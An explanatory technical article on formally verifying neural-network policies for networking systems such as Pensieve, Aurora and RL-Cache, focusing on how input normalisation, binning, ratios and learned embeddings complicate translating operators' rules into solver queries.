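# Verifying learned networking policies whose input features are not in human terms

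## Learned networking policies and what it means to verify them

Software in computer networks repeatedly makes small decisions, such as how fast a sender transmits, which version of a video segment a player requests, and whether a server keeps a copy of a file it has just delivered. For decades engineers wrote the rules for these decisions by hand, but researchers now also train neural networks to make them. The trained neural network, called a *policy*, maps measurements of a network or system to an action. It consists of numerical weights, often many thousands, that nobody chose individually, so inspecting them reveals very little about what the policy will do in an unusual situation.

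Formal verification is a family of methods for proving mathematically that a system obeys a stated rule on every input the rule covers. In *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) presented what they believed to be the first verification framework for policies of this kind. They note that a single proof can cover infinitely many inputs, whereas a test covers only one. The rule is hard to state because it has to refer to the numbers the policy receives, and an operator (the person responsible for running the network) often thinks in different ones.

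### How training produces a policy

Most of these policies are trained with reinforcement learning. At each step *t*, the policy receives a description of the current state, *s*ₜ, and outputs an action, *a*ₜ. The environment then returns a numerical reward, *r*ₜ. A training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to raise the expected sum Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

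The designer of a learned networking policy supplies a score. Pensieve, a policy for streaming video, is a typical case. In one of the scoring schemes used in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao et al., 2017), each piece of video adds its bitrate in megabits per second to the score. Each second of stalled playback subtracts 4.3 points, and each change of bitrate between neighbouring pieces subtracts the size of the change. Pensieve was trained in a simulator that replayed recorded network conditions and covered 100 hours of video in ten minutes.

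An operator might think it obvious that a player with plenty of buffered video and a fast connection should not request the worst picture quality, but nothing in this procedure enforces that. The score penalizes this choice in the situations the simulator produced, and the policy may still make it in other situations. This matters a lot in networking because designers routinely train on synthetic or simulated links and then expect the policy to work on real ones.

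### Four policies

Pensieve decides the bitrate of the next *chunk*, a segment of about four seconds of video. It has six bitrates to choose from, between 300 and 4,300 kilobits per second, and its network outputs a probability for each. It takes 25 input features in six groups:

- the throughput measured during each of the last eight downloads
- the time each of those eight downloads took
- the size of the next chunk at each of the six bitrates
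- the amount of video waiting in the player's buffer
- the number of chunks left in the video
- the bitrate of the last chunk

As its designers describe it, every one of these is a quantity with a name and a unit.

Aurora is a congestion controller. It sets how fast a sender puts data onto a link whose capacity and other users it cannot measure directly. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (Jay, Rotman and colleagues, 2018) introduced it, and *Fair-Aurora* (2026) still presents it as the learned alternative to CUBIC and BBR, two hand-designed controllers. Aurora divides time into short intervals and computes three statistics for each. The *latency ratio* is the mean delay in the interval divided by the lowest mean delay in any interval of the connection so far. The *sending ratio* is the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged, so it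 equals 1 when every packet arrives and 2 when half are lost. The *latency gradient* is the rate at which delay is rising or falling. With a history of ten intervals, Aurora has 30 inputs. It has a single output, *a*. The sender multiplies its rate by 1 + 0.025*a* when *a* is positive and divides it by 1 − 0.025*a* when *a* is negative. For example, an output of 2 raises a rate of 10 megabits per second to 10.5.

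Jay and colleagues chose ratios because delay in milliseconds varies from link to link, and they wanted a policy that would carry over between links. The results fit that reasoning, though other parts of the design may also have contributed. Aurora was trained on links of 1.2 to 6 megabits per second, and in tests it filled links of up to 128 megabits per second almost completely. The reward, unlike the inputs, is in terms an operator would recognise. It is 10 times throughput in packets per second, minus 1,000 times latency in seconds, minus 2,000 times the share of packets lost.

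RL-Cache (Kirilin, Sundarrajan and colleagues, 2020) decides which objects to cache in a content delivery network, a fleet of servers that keep copies of popular files close to users. When a user requests an object that the server does not hold, the server fetches it from elsewhere, and RL-Cache decides whether to admit it to the cache. It describes each object by eight features. One is the object's size in bytes. Four measure recency: the seconds since the last request for the object, the number of requests for any object since then, and a smoothed version of each. The other three are the object's share of all requests so far, that share divided by the size, and that share multiplied by the size. A neural network takes these features and outputs a probability of admitting the object, which the server rounds to yes or no. In training, the algorithm simulates many sequences of admission decisions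 over the same stretch of traffic, keeps the 10% with the highest hit rates, and adjusts the network's weights to make those decisions more likely.

The last example, Decima, schedules jobs on a computing cluster. According to *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2018), a graph neural network first condenses the waiting jobs into *learned embeddings*, and the part that makes the decision receives only these embeddings. They are vectors whose contents are determined by training and whose coordinates have no assigned meaning.

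### A verification query, worked by hand

A *property* is a statement that whenever the inputs satisfy one condition (the precondition), the output satisfies another (the postcondition). Engineers check a property by looking for a violation. They write a *verification query* consisting of the network *N*, the precondition *P*, and the negation of the postcondition, usually written *Q*, and then search for an input *x* for which *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*N*(*x*)) both hold. Any such input is a *counterexample*, meaning that the policy violates the property on it. If no such input exists, the property is proved.

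Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, give a toy network small enough to do on paper. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Its neurons use the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise. The two neurons of the first layer compute

*a* = ReLU(*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 1)
*b* = ReLU(−5*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2)

For the input (1, 1) this gives *a* = ReLU(4) = 4 and *b* = ReLU(−2) = 0. With *b* at zero, the second layer reduces to

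*c* = ReLU(−2*a* + 1) = ReLU(−7) = 0
*d* = ReLU(3*a* − 3) = ReLU(9) = 9

and the output is *y* = *c* − 2*d* = −18.

Suppose the desired property is that the output is positive for every input. Then *P* is empty and *Q* is "*y* ≤ 0". The query has a solution, (1, 1), so the property is false.

A narrower property is that the output is negative whenever *x*₁ lies between 1 and 2 and *x*₂ lies between 0 and 1. *Q* becomes "*y* ≥ 0". Inside this box, −5*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2 is at most −2, so *b* is zero. *a* is at least 2, so *c* is zero and *d* equals 3*a* − 3, or 3*x*₁ + 6*x*₂. The output is therefore −6*x*₁ − 12*x*₂, which is at most −6 everywhere in the box. The query has no solution, which proves the property for every point in the box without testing any of them individually.

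Queries about real policies take the same form. Researchers running Pensieve on a limited set of network traces had noticed that it hardly ever picked certain bitrates, even when conditions seemed ideal for them. Dethise, Canini and Narodytska turned this observation into a query in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*. Their precondition was that the last four throughput measurements equal 1,200 kilobits per second, with every other input free. The negated postcondition was that the 1,200-kilobit option gets the highest probability of the six. The solver found no solution, which proves that no buffer level, download history or set of chunk sizes makes 1,200 the most probable choice on a steady 1,200-kilobit connection. Pensieve still picks that bitrate occasionally, because it draws its choice at random from the six probabilities.

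### What the solvers do

The proof on paper was easy because every ReLU's input stayed on one side of zero throughout the box, which reduced the network to one linear formula. In a larger box, some neurons switch between on and off, and each combination of on and off gives its own linear formula. A network with *n* such neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations. Eliyahu and colleagues count 48 neurons in Aurora and 384 in Pensieve. Even 2⁴⁸ is about 280 trillion, so a practical solver has to rule out large groups of combinations at once.

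Two kinds of solver are common. A solver for *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) combines logical search with arithmetic. It sets certain neurons to on or off, checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution, and backtracks if they do not. Marabou, which both Kazak and colleagues and Eliyahu and colleagues used, is an SMT solver. A solver for *mixed-integer linear programming* (MILP) handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Dethise and colleagues used a commercial one, CPLEX. The MILP encoding gives each neuron a switch *z* that is 0 or 1, plus an output *y* and a slack variable *s* that cannot be negative. One constraint sets *y* − *s* equal to the neuron's weighted sum, and others force *s* to be zero when *z* = 1 and *y* to be zero when *z* = 0. For neuron *b* at the input (1, 1), the weighted sum is −2, so the only solution is *z* =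 0, *y* = 0 and *s* = 2, which matches the ReLU output of 0.

ReLU suits both kinds because it consists of two straight pieces. Smooth functions can't be split this way. A policy's last layer is usually a softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities. The softmax is smooth, but it preserves the order of the scores, so a query about which option ranks highest can use the scores directly. Curved functions inside the network are harder to handle. Aurora's neurons originally used the hyperbolic tangent, and Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it with ReLU and retrained the network before verifying anything. The new network earned similar rewards, but the proofs apply to it and not to the original. RL-Cache uses a function with an exponential curve below zero. Dethise and colleagues substituted a version made of straight pieces, and they accept that this weakens the guarantee because the encoded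 network can differ from the real one.

A verification method is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. The two solvers above are both sound and complete for ReLU networks, apart from rounding error, which Dethise and colleagues consider negligible at CPLEX's precision of 10⁻⁸.

"Given enough time" matters because the problem is NP-complete and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Dethise and colleagues tried to establish whether arbitrary values for all the latency measurements could change one particular Pensieve decision, but the solver had produced no answer after an hour. When they let only the four most recent measurements vary, it proved in about seven seconds that the decision would not change.

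Other tools give up completeness for speed. They compute a range that is guaranteed to contain every possible output, and if the whole range satisfies the postcondition, the property is proved. On the box from the toy example, *a* lies between 2 and 5, so *d* lies between 3 and 12 and the output lies between −24 and −6, which proves the property. If the range is too wide to decide, the tool reports the result as unknown.

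The solver treats the inputs as free variables, so it may also return a *spurious counterexample*, a combination of inputs that no real situation could produce. An engineer can easily exclude some of these by adding constraints, such as that Pensieve's last bitrate is one of six values and that the buffer cannot hold more than its capacity. Others are harder to exclude. For example, each past throughput multiplied by its download time must equal the size of a chunk that existed, but a constraint on the product of two variables is not linear. The same concern arises with whiRL, Eliyahu and colleagues' verifier, which chains copies of a network to cover several decisions in a row.

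### Problem space and input space

The proof about Pensieve's 1,200-kilobit option had a precondition on throughput, which anyone who works in networking could understand. Throughput in kilobits per second is an *intelligible feature*, an input that refers to a concrete quantity an operator can reason about. Dethise and colleagues assume that operators will write all their properties over such features.

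Many systems apply a fixed or learned function, called a *transformation*, to the measurements before passing them to the policy. It may multiply by a constant, take a logarithm, form a ratio as Aurora does, or run an encoder as Decima does. The *problem space* contains the quantities in human units, before the transformation, and the *input space* contains the numbers that the policy receives after it. For a transformation *T* and a situation *p* in the problem space, the running system computes *N*(*T*(*p*)). An operator's rule is about *p*, but the precondition in a verification query is about *x*, the input to *N*. If *T* leaves the measurements unchanged, *p* and *x* are the same, and the operator's rule can go into the query almost word for word.

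RL-Cache shows what happens otherwise. An operator may want a guarantee that the cache admits small objects that were requested recently. (Dethise and colleagues raise a similar rule, that the cache should prefer a small, recent object over a large, stale one.) With illustrative thresholds, the guarantee might be that if an object is smaller than 10,000 bytes and was last requested less than 60 seconds ago, the probability of admitting it exceeds the probability of rejecting it. Size in bytes and seconds since the last request are both among the eight features that Kirilin and colleagues list, so this query seems ready to run.

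Kirilin and colleagues transform those eight features before they enter the network. They divide the range of each feature into ten or fewer bins and use each bin value as an input. They do the same with a historical version of each feature, a weighted average over past requests. Eight features, ten bins and two versions make up to 160 inputs. Up to 20 of them derive from size and up to 80 from the four measures of recency, but none is a number of bytes or seconds. The solver will accept any linear constraint on the 160 inputs, but "smaller than 10,000 bytes" is a constraint on size in bytes, which is not a variable in the query.

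## How transformed inputs break the link to operators' terms

The RL-Cache rule about small, recently requested objects is a claim about bytes and seconds. It covers everything that happens between the measurement and the decision, including the binning. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, write *f* for the network and *e* for the transformation. Here *x* is a situation in human units, such as an object of 8,000 bytes last requested 20 seconds ago, and *z* = *e*(*x*) is the policy's input. With *P* as the precondition and *Q* as the desired postcondition (here the postcondition itself, not its negation), the operator wants a proof that

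for every *x*, if *P*(*x*) holds, then *Q*(*f*(*e*(*x*))) holds.

A solver that receives only *f* works with *z*, so the statement it can settle is

for every *z* in *e*(*P*), *Q*(*f*(*z*)) holds,

where *e*(*P*), the *image* of the precondition, is the set of points *e*(*x*) that come from situations satisfying *P*. If *Q* concerns only the output, the two statements are equivalent. So the query lacks just one thing, a description of *e*(*P*), but the solver can't work it out without *e*. Somebody has to supply it. (Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical way to link proofs about a network to proofs about the program around it the *embedding gap*.)

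Suppose an engineer supplies a set *S* as a best guess at the image *e*(*P*). If *S* contains all of *e*(*P*) and some extra points, a proof over *S* still establishes the operator's rule, but a counterexample may be one of the extra points. If *S* leaves out part of *e*(*P*), the solver can report no violation even though the policy breaks the rule in one of the omitted situations. The second error is more dangerous because the solver's answer looks the same as a valid proof.

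### What the common transformations do

Designers transform inputs mainly because it helps networks train better. A neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and training corrects each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. If one input is a bitrate of 4,300 kilobits per second and another is a buffer of 10 seconds, the bitrate's weight gets corrections 430 times as large, purely because of the units. *ProDVI* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in networks that also learn to predict their next observation, where the inputs with the widest ranges can dominate the prediction error and cause the network to underemphasise the rest.

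*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a large comparison of training choices, found input normalisation crucial to performance in every test environment except one, and recommends always using it. Those environments were simulations of moving bodies, so the result applies to network control only by analogy.

How hard it is to describe *e*(*P*) depends on whether the engineer knows *e*, whether *e* stays fixed, whether *x* can be recovered from *z*, and how *e* changes the shape of a region. Shape matters because solvers take linear constraints, which describe regions with straight edges. In the table, a "box" is a region in which each feature has its own lower and upper limit.

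| Transformation | Known? | Fixed? | Invertible? | Effect on shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling by constants | If someone recorded the constants | Yes | Yes | Straight edges stay straight |
| Running mean and deviation | If someone saved the statistics | Only once frozen | Yes, at any one moment | Same as scaling |
| Logarithm | Yes, given the base and any offset | Yes | Yes, for positive values | A box stays a box, but most slanted edges bend |
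| Quantile | If the training quantiles survive | Yes | Not beyond the training range | A box stays a box, but slanted edges bend |
| Clipping | If someone recorded the limits | Yes | Not beyond the limits | Everything outside the limits collapses onto them |
| Ratio to a past minimum | The formula is, the minimum often is not | The minimum changes | No | A narrow range can spread over every possible ratio |
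| Difference | Yes | Yes | No, the starting level is lost | Straight edges stay straight |
| Category code | If the codebook survives | Yes | Yes | Separate points |
| Bins | If the bin edges survive | Yes | No | Separate points |
| Learned embedding | The weights are | After training | Rarely | Regions bend and fold |

Scaling inputs by known constants is nearly harmless. *Vehicle* gives the example of a controller that keeps a car on a road, using its current and previous position in metres. The transformation (*x* + 4)/8 maps readings between −4 and 4 to numbers between 0 and 1, so "within 3.25 metres of the centre" becomes "*z* between 0.09375 and 0.90625". The postcondition also mentions the positions, so it needs translating too. It requires the output, plus twice the current reading, minus the previous one, to lie between −1.25 and 1.25. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the scaled current and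 previous readings, that sum becomes the output + 16*z*₁ − 8*z*₂ − 4. This expression is hard to check by eye, but it is exact and linear.

With a running mean and deviation, the same formula applies, but the constants come from the data and keep changing during training. Designers accept this because it seems to work better than fixing the constants early. In *SimBa*'s (2024) tests, constants fixed at the start of training did slightly worse than constants that kept adapting. *RLeXplore* (2024) compared running normalization with min-max scaling, which uses the smallest and largest values, on the inputs of modules that reward exploration. Running normalization generally gave less variable and better final results.

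Logarithms suit quantities that vary over a wide range. Object sizes in Kirilin and colleagues' traces vary by up to two orders of magnitude, and a base-10 logarithm turns 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 bytes into 3, 4 and 5. If *z* is the transformed size, "smaller than 10,000 bytes" becomes *z* < 4, or *z* < 9.21 with natural logarithms. A rule about a sum, such as "these two delays add up to at least 10 seconds", has a curved boundary after the transformation, so a linear solver can't handle it directly. But Pensieve's constraint on throughput times download time would become linear if the inputs were logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms.

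A quantile transformation replaces a value with the share of training values below it. If 90% of the throughput measurements in training were below 6 megabits per second, 6 becomes 0.9. This spreads out crowded values and removes extreme values. Clipping also removes extreme values, by replacing anything beyond a limit with the limit.

Ratios and differences remove whatever two situations have in common, which helps a policy carry over from one link to another, but they also create dependencies between features. In RL-Cache, multiplying the ratio of frequency to size by the product of frequency and size must give the frequency squared, and a linear solver can't express that constraint. In one video trace, where most requests are for chunks of about 10 megabytes, Kirilin and colleagues measured a correlation of 1.00 between frequency and frequency times size. Real objects therefore occupy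 a very thin part of the feature space, and a solver searching the whole space could easily return an object that cannot exist.

A neural network takes numbers as input, so a connection type such as wired, Wi-Fi or cellular has to be coded as numbers. *One-hot* coding uses one input per category, so Wi-Fi becomes (0, 1, 0). The solver treats these inputs as continuous, so it can consider (0.5, 0.5, 0), a connection that is half wired and half Wi-Fi. Dethise and colleagues handle discrete inputs by adding an indicator for each allowed value and requiring exactly one indicator to equal 1. Coding the categories as 1, 2 and 3 takes only one input, but a range such as "at most 2" then groups wired with Wi-Fi only because they come first in the list.

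Learned embeddings are useful when the raw input has no fixed size, as in Decima, where the number of waiting jobs varies. Training determines what information the embeddings keep.

### When the constants are lost or stale

Suppose a policy receives throughput as *z* = (*x* − 3)/2, where 3 and 2 are the mean and standard deviation in megabits per second. An operator's rule applies to connections of at most 1 megabit per second, so an engineer correctly writes the precondition as *z* ≤ −1. But if the running system uses a mean of 4, the same inequality covers connections of up to 2 megabits per second.

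In this case, connections of at most 1 megabit per second now have *z* ≤ −1.5, which is inside the region the solver checked, so the proof still covers them. The engineer may waste time on a counterexample at *z* = −1, which looks like a 1-megabit connection but is now a 2-megabit one. If the mean falls to 2.5 instead, *z* ≤ −1 covers throughput only up to 0.5 megabits per second. A connection at 0.8 megabits per second reaches the policy as −0.85, so the proof no longer applies to it. For a rule about fast connections, a rise in the mean is harmful and a fall is harmless. The deviation matters too. With a mean of 3 and a deviation of 4, *z* ≤ −1 would require a negative throughput, so the proof would cover no connections.

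Constants get lost because training libraries often store them apart from the policy. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_normalize* puts the moving averages in a wrapper around the training environment, which is saved and loaded separately. An engineer who receives only the policy's weights has *f* but not *e*. The documentation for lagom, another library, warns users to save and load the scalings because otherwise the agent's measured performance will be incorrect. Gymnasium, a library of reinforcement learning environments, cautions that its normaliser gives wrong values if it is newly created or the policy has recently changed. The normaliser also updates its statistics at every step unless the user switches this off.

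If the updates continue after deployment, the policy's behaviour changes even though its weights do not. How quickly it changes depends on how the normaliser averages its inputs. The normaliser in *NASDAQ* (2026), designed for training on shifting data, updates its mean after each episode unless the return is abnormally low. The rule is *m* ← β*m* + (1 − β)μ, where μ is the mean of the latest episode. For example, with β = 0.99, if *m* starts at 3 and the policy moves to connections that average 5, *m* reaches 4 after 69 episodes. After a long training run, an average over the whole history would move much more slowly, since each new observation counts for less.

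Old logs can also break the link to operators' terms. *SimBa* notes that when a wrapper normalises observations as they arrive, identical observations enter the training record with different values, depending on when they were collected. Dethise and colleagues can infer an input's valid range automatically from its lowest and highest values in a dataset. In such a log, those limits would mix values normalised with different constants, so they would not correspond to a definite range in human units.

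Even the normalisation formula may be wrong for some inputs. *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (2018) describes one team's running normaliser, which handled most observations of a simulated human body well. The strength of a hip muscle, however, could have a deviation of exactly zero, and the code then passed it through unchanged. In other cases the initial deviation was close to zero, and dividing by it produced values so large that they saturated the network. The team replaced automatic normalisation with constants set by hand. An engineer who assumed that every input was (*x* − mean)/deviation would have mistranslated any rule about that muscle.

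These problems are mathematically simple, and careful record-keeping fixes most of them. The engineer can freeze the statistics when training ends, store them with the weights, and verify the policy with the same values that the running system loads. *SimBa*'s result about fixed constants does not apply here, because it concerns constants chosen before training.

### When different situations become the same input

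If *e*(*x*) = *e*(*x*′), then *f*(*e*(*x*)) = *f*(*e*(*x*′)) whatever the weights of *f* are, so training cannot make the policy treat the two situations differently.

Aurora's latency ratio breaks this link by design. Suppose latency stays at its minimum on two paths, 20 milliseconds on one and 200 milliseconds on the other. The latency ratio is 1.0 on both. If no packets are lost, both paths also have a sending ratio of 1 and a latency gradient of 0, so all 30 inputs are identical.

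Now suppose an operator wants a rule that the sender must not speed up when latency is above 150 milliseconds. The rule can't apply to the slow path without also applying to the fast one. A path with latency above 150 milliseconds can have any latency ratio from 1 upwards, depending on its minimum latency, so a rule written in terms of the ratio has to cover every possible value. It becomes "never speed up", which no useful congestion controller satisfies.

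If a solver finds that Aurora raises its sending rate when every latency ratio is 1.0, every gradient is 0 and no packets are lost, the counterexample is real. Some slow paths produce those inputs, and on them the policy breaks the operator's rule. Rewording the query won't help, so the operator has to drop the rule, give the policy another input, or enforce the rule outside the policy.

The inputs match exactly only while latency stays flat. If latency rises by 1 millisecond on both paths over the same time, the gradients are equal, but the ratio rises to 1.05 on the fast path and 1.005 on the slow one. The policy could in principle compute the absolute latency from these values, so the inputs still contain some information about milliseconds, but in a form no operator would think to write a rule about.

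Rules stated as ratios can still be worth checking. Eliyahu and colleagues wrote several for Aurora, and described "close-to-minimum latency" as a latency ratio between 1.00 and 1.01. One rule required the sender to eventually speed up when latency is this low and no packets are lost. The solver found a violation in which Aurora keeps slowing down until it reaches its minimum rate and stays there, which is a serious fault on a link of any speed.

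The limits in that precondition are harder to interpret. The paper describes its choice of constants as fairly ad hoc. A ratio of 1.01 allows 0.2 milliseconds of extra delay on the 20-millisecond path and 2 milliseconds on the 200-millisecond path. In Jay and colleagues' tests, real packet processing added noise of around 1 millisecond. Averaging over an interval reduces this noise, but an average just 1 millisecond above the minimum gives a ratio of 1.05 on the 20-millisecond path, well outside the precondition. The rule may therefore rarely apply on the fastest paths, even though it seems to cover excellent conditions on every path.

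Another problem is that the "minimum" covers only the current connection. If other traffic has already filled the queue when the connection starts, and the queue stays full, a path that would take 20 milliseconds when empty might show 200 milliseconds in every interval. The ratio would still be 1.0, so the precondition would classify the latency as excellent even though the operator would call the path congested.

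Clipping turns different extreme values into the same input. By default, lagom clips normalised inputs at 10, so if throughput has a mean of 3 megabits per second and a standard deviation of 2, every throughput of 23 megabits per second or more becomes the same number. A rule meant only for gigabit connections would therefore also apply at 23 megabits per second. This loss may be easy to avoid by not clipping, since *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* found little evidence that clipping normalised observations helps.

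Binning merges values throughout a feature's range, but only values that are close together. If ten bins divided a hundredfold range of object sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale, each bin would span a factor of about 1.6. The operator's threshold of 10,000 bytes might then fall inside a bin running from 8,000 to 12,600. An engineer can include the whole bin, which means proving a slightly stronger rule than the operator asked for, or exclude it and prove the rule only up to 8,000 bytes. Either is acceptable as long as the operator knows which option the engineer chose. If a threshold falls exactly on a bin edge, the engineer can check the operator's rule as stated.

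### When the coordinates have no names

An engineer may know a learned encoder *e* completely, because its weights are available and fixed after training, and anyone can run it on a particular situation. But no one can look at a coordinate of the resulting embedding and tell which jobs, delays or file sizes it refers to.

The coordinates are also partly arbitrary. Suppose the encoder ends in a linear layer, and the decision-making part of the network starts by multiplying the embedding *z* by a matrix *W*. For any invertible matrix *R*, we can change the encoder to output *Rz* and replace *W* with *WR*⁻¹. The policy still makes the same decisions, because (*WR*⁻¹)(*Rz*) = *Wz*, but the new coordinates are mixtures of the old ones. A constraint such as "*z*₇ is at most 0.5" therefore has meaning only for one particular trained encoder. Training the same design again could give the seventh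 coordinate a completely different role.

Writing down the image is no easier, because an encoder that uses ReLUs can turn even a simple box of situations into a very large number of pieces. A box drawn around the encodings of a few thousand situations that satisfy the precondition may miss situations that nobody sampled, in which case a proof over the box does not establish the rule. The box also almost certainly includes vectors that the encoder never produces.

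### Features for models and features for people

Giving every coordinate a name would not be enough. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, distinguish the *model-ready* feature space, which contains features in the form the model expects, from the *interpretable* feature space, which contains them in a form that people can use to make decisions. They break "interpretable" down into several properties that a feature can have separately:

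- A *readable* feature has a description in words its users know.
- A *human-worded* feature has the description those users would find most natural.
- An *understandable* feature refers to a real-world quantity that they can reason about.
- A *meaningful* feature is one they have reason to think is related to the outcome.
- A *trackable* feature can be traced back to the raw data behind it.
- A *simulatable* feature comes with enough information to recompute it from those data.

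Their running example is a model that predicts a car's top speed. Horsepower is readable, understandable and meaningful. Normalised horsepower is still readable and meaningful, but no longer understandable. An engineered feature called "x12" may predict speed well but have none of the properties people need. "log(humidity)" is readable, since anyone can see what it is, but they doubt that users can reason about it.

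Whether a feature is understandable depends on the audience, and Zytek and colleagues make an exception for calculated features that are common concepts in a field. RL-Cache's ratio of frequency to size might qualify because cache engineers already use rules that combine the two, though it would puzzle most people. Aurora's latency ratio is probably understandable to a congestion-control specialist, but less so to someone who promises customers a delay in milliseconds.

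For verification, simulatability matters as much as understandability. An operator can only write a sensible precondition over quantities they understand, but translating it into the input space requires the exact calculation behind each feature. "Recent throughput", for example, is understandable, but it could mean the last measurement, the mean of the last eight or a smoothed average. The engineer can't compute the precondition's image in the input space without knowing which calculation was used and its constants.

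Zytek and colleagues based the taxonomy on practical experience in child welfare, online education, healthcare, satellite monitoring and cybersecurity, and they describe it as partial. They had little earlier work to build on. Of the 106 papers they reviewed on interpretable features, 30 offered any definition or measure of the term, and only one directly measured interpretability with users. None of their cases involved writing rules for a solver. In the case closest to networking, security analysts were looking for compromised machines. Their model used summary features, such as the number of failed domain-name lookups, but the analysts found the underlying logs more useful because they had to see which domains a machine had contacted.

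Zytek and colleagues recommend reversing model-ready transformations before showing features to people, by undoing scaling, squaring square roots, and turning one-hot codes back into categories. This works well for a solver's counterexample, which is a single point. With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, *z* = −1 converts back to 1 megabit per second, and an operator can judge whether the situation is realistic. If the transformation maps several situations to the same input, one counterexample converts back to all of them, such as every lossless path on which latency is at its minimum. A precondition has to be converted in the other direction, from operators' terms to model inputs. It usually contains infinitely many situations, so converting them one at a time will never produce the full set of corresponding inputs.

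## Rewriting the property in the transformed inputs

Dethise and colleagues handle transformed inputs by applying the same transformation to the property. Operators still write their properties over intelligible features, and a tool converts each property into constraints on the numbers that the network receives. Dethise and colleagues regard the restriction to intelligible features as inherent to checking high-level behaviour. This seems right, because an operator who doesn't know what an input means can't say what the policy should do when that input is large.

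The approach also works without retraining the network or replacing it with a simpler one. The translation happens in one place, where an engineer can check it, so operators don't each have to do it in their heads when they write rules. The tool reads the weights from a file, so an engineer can check a retrained policy with the same structure against the same rules by swapping the file. This would suit RL-Cache, since Kirilin and colleagues expect to retrain it periodically and send each new network to the servers. A rule such as "admit small, recently requested objects" could stay the same across versions, provided the converter also gets each version's transformation constants.

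### Four predicates

Operators who use the tool don't have to write solver constraints by hand. They combine four predicates:

- *constant* fixes a variable at one value
- *inrange* gives a variable a lower and an upper limit
- *inset* restricts a variable to a finite list of values, such as Pensieve's six bitrates
- *maximum* states that one variable is, or is not, the largest in a group

The last one is mostly for outputs. To state that Pensieve's third option has the highest score, the tool adds six switches, one for each option's score, including the third. Each switch equals 1 exactly when the third score is at least as large as that option's score, and the tool requires the switches to add up to 6. The framework also accepts linear relations, such as a limit on a weighted sum of several inputs.

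These few constraints can express many practical questions. To check whether an attacker could change a decision by tampering with measurements, an operator can give each input a range around its original value and add the condition that the original choice is not the maximum. To check whether a decision would stay the same if a measurement were lost, the operator can fix all the other inputs and let the missing one take any valid value. Every query that Dethise and colleagues report for Pensieve restricts the inputs using only fixed values, ranges and finite sets.

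### When the conversion is exact

Suppose the transformation converts each feature separately with a continuous function *t* that always increases. Then *x* lies between *l* and *h* exactly when *t*(*x*) lies between *t*(*l*) and *t*(*h*), so the tool only has to convert the two limits, and the translation is exact. If the function always decreases, the limits swap places. With several features, the tool converts each range separately, so a box in the problem space becomes a box in the input space.

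Finite sets are easier still, because the tool can apply *t* to each value. With base-10 logarithms, bitrates of 300, 750 and 1,200 kilobits per second become 2.477, 2.875 and 3.079. This works for any function, whether or not it always increases.

The tool converts only the ends of a range, so it matters whether the function keeps rising or keeps falling across that range. Suppose a designer feeds a network the squared distance between the buffer and a target of 5 seconds. Buffers of 2 and 8 seconds both become 9, so for the range "2 to 8 seconds" the tool would check only the input 9, although the buffers in that range produce every value from 0 to 9. The solver could then report a proof that covers almost none of the situations the operator meant to check.

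Each feature is computed by its own function, and several of these functions can use the same quantity. In RL-Cache, a limit on size also restricts the two features that combine size with frequency. If the tool does not restrict those two features, a proof still holds, but without extra input constraints to exclude impossible objects, a counterexample may be one.

### The convexity condition

Dethise and colleagues claim more broadly that a solver can use the transformed features to check any linear property over intelligible features, if the transformation turns a convex region into a finite set of convex regions. A region is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a box but not an L-shape. If the transformation produces three convex regions, the tool creates three properties and checks each separately. The original property holds if all three do.

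Convexity matters here because a solver that must satisfy several linear constraints at once always searches a convex region with flat sides. A convex region can also have curved sides, as a disc does, and no finite list of linear constraints describes such a region exactly. So a linear solver may not be able to check a rule exactly even when the rule meets the condition. Other simple rules don't meet the condition at all. Both problems can arise with logarithms.

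Imagine a version of Pensieve that receives the base-10 logarithm of each download time. Let *a* and *b* be the last two download times in seconds, and let *u* = log₁₀ *a* and *v* = log₁₀ *b* be the inputs that the network sees. A range for *a* or *b* converts exactly, as above. Now take a rule that applies when the two downloads took at most 10 seconds in total. The precondition *a* + *b* ≤ 10 is linear, but in terms of the network's inputs it becomes

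10ᵘ + 10ᵛ ≤ 10.

This region is convex. For two pairs of download times, (*a*₁, *b*₁) and (*a*₂, *b*₂), the point halfway between them in the input space corresponds to the geometric means √(*a*₁*a*₂) and √(*b*₁*b*₂). A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so if both pairs add up to at most 10 seconds, the halfway pair does too. For example, halfway between (1, 9) and (9, 1) is (3, 3), which adds up to 6.

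The edge of the region is a curve, though, so the engineer has to approximate it. One way is to enclose the region in straight lines that touch the curve. The line that touches it at *a* = *b* = 5 is *u* + *v* = 1.398. The engineer can add the lines that touch it at (1, 9) and (9, 1), along with an upper limit of 10 seconds on each download. The resulting shape has five straight edges and contains every pair that adds up to at most 10 seconds, plus some extra pairs that add up to as much as 11.1. A proof over this shape therefore proves the operator's rule. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the engineer can check whether it is one of the extra pairs by converting it back to seconds and adding. Using more lines makes the shape fit the region more closely.

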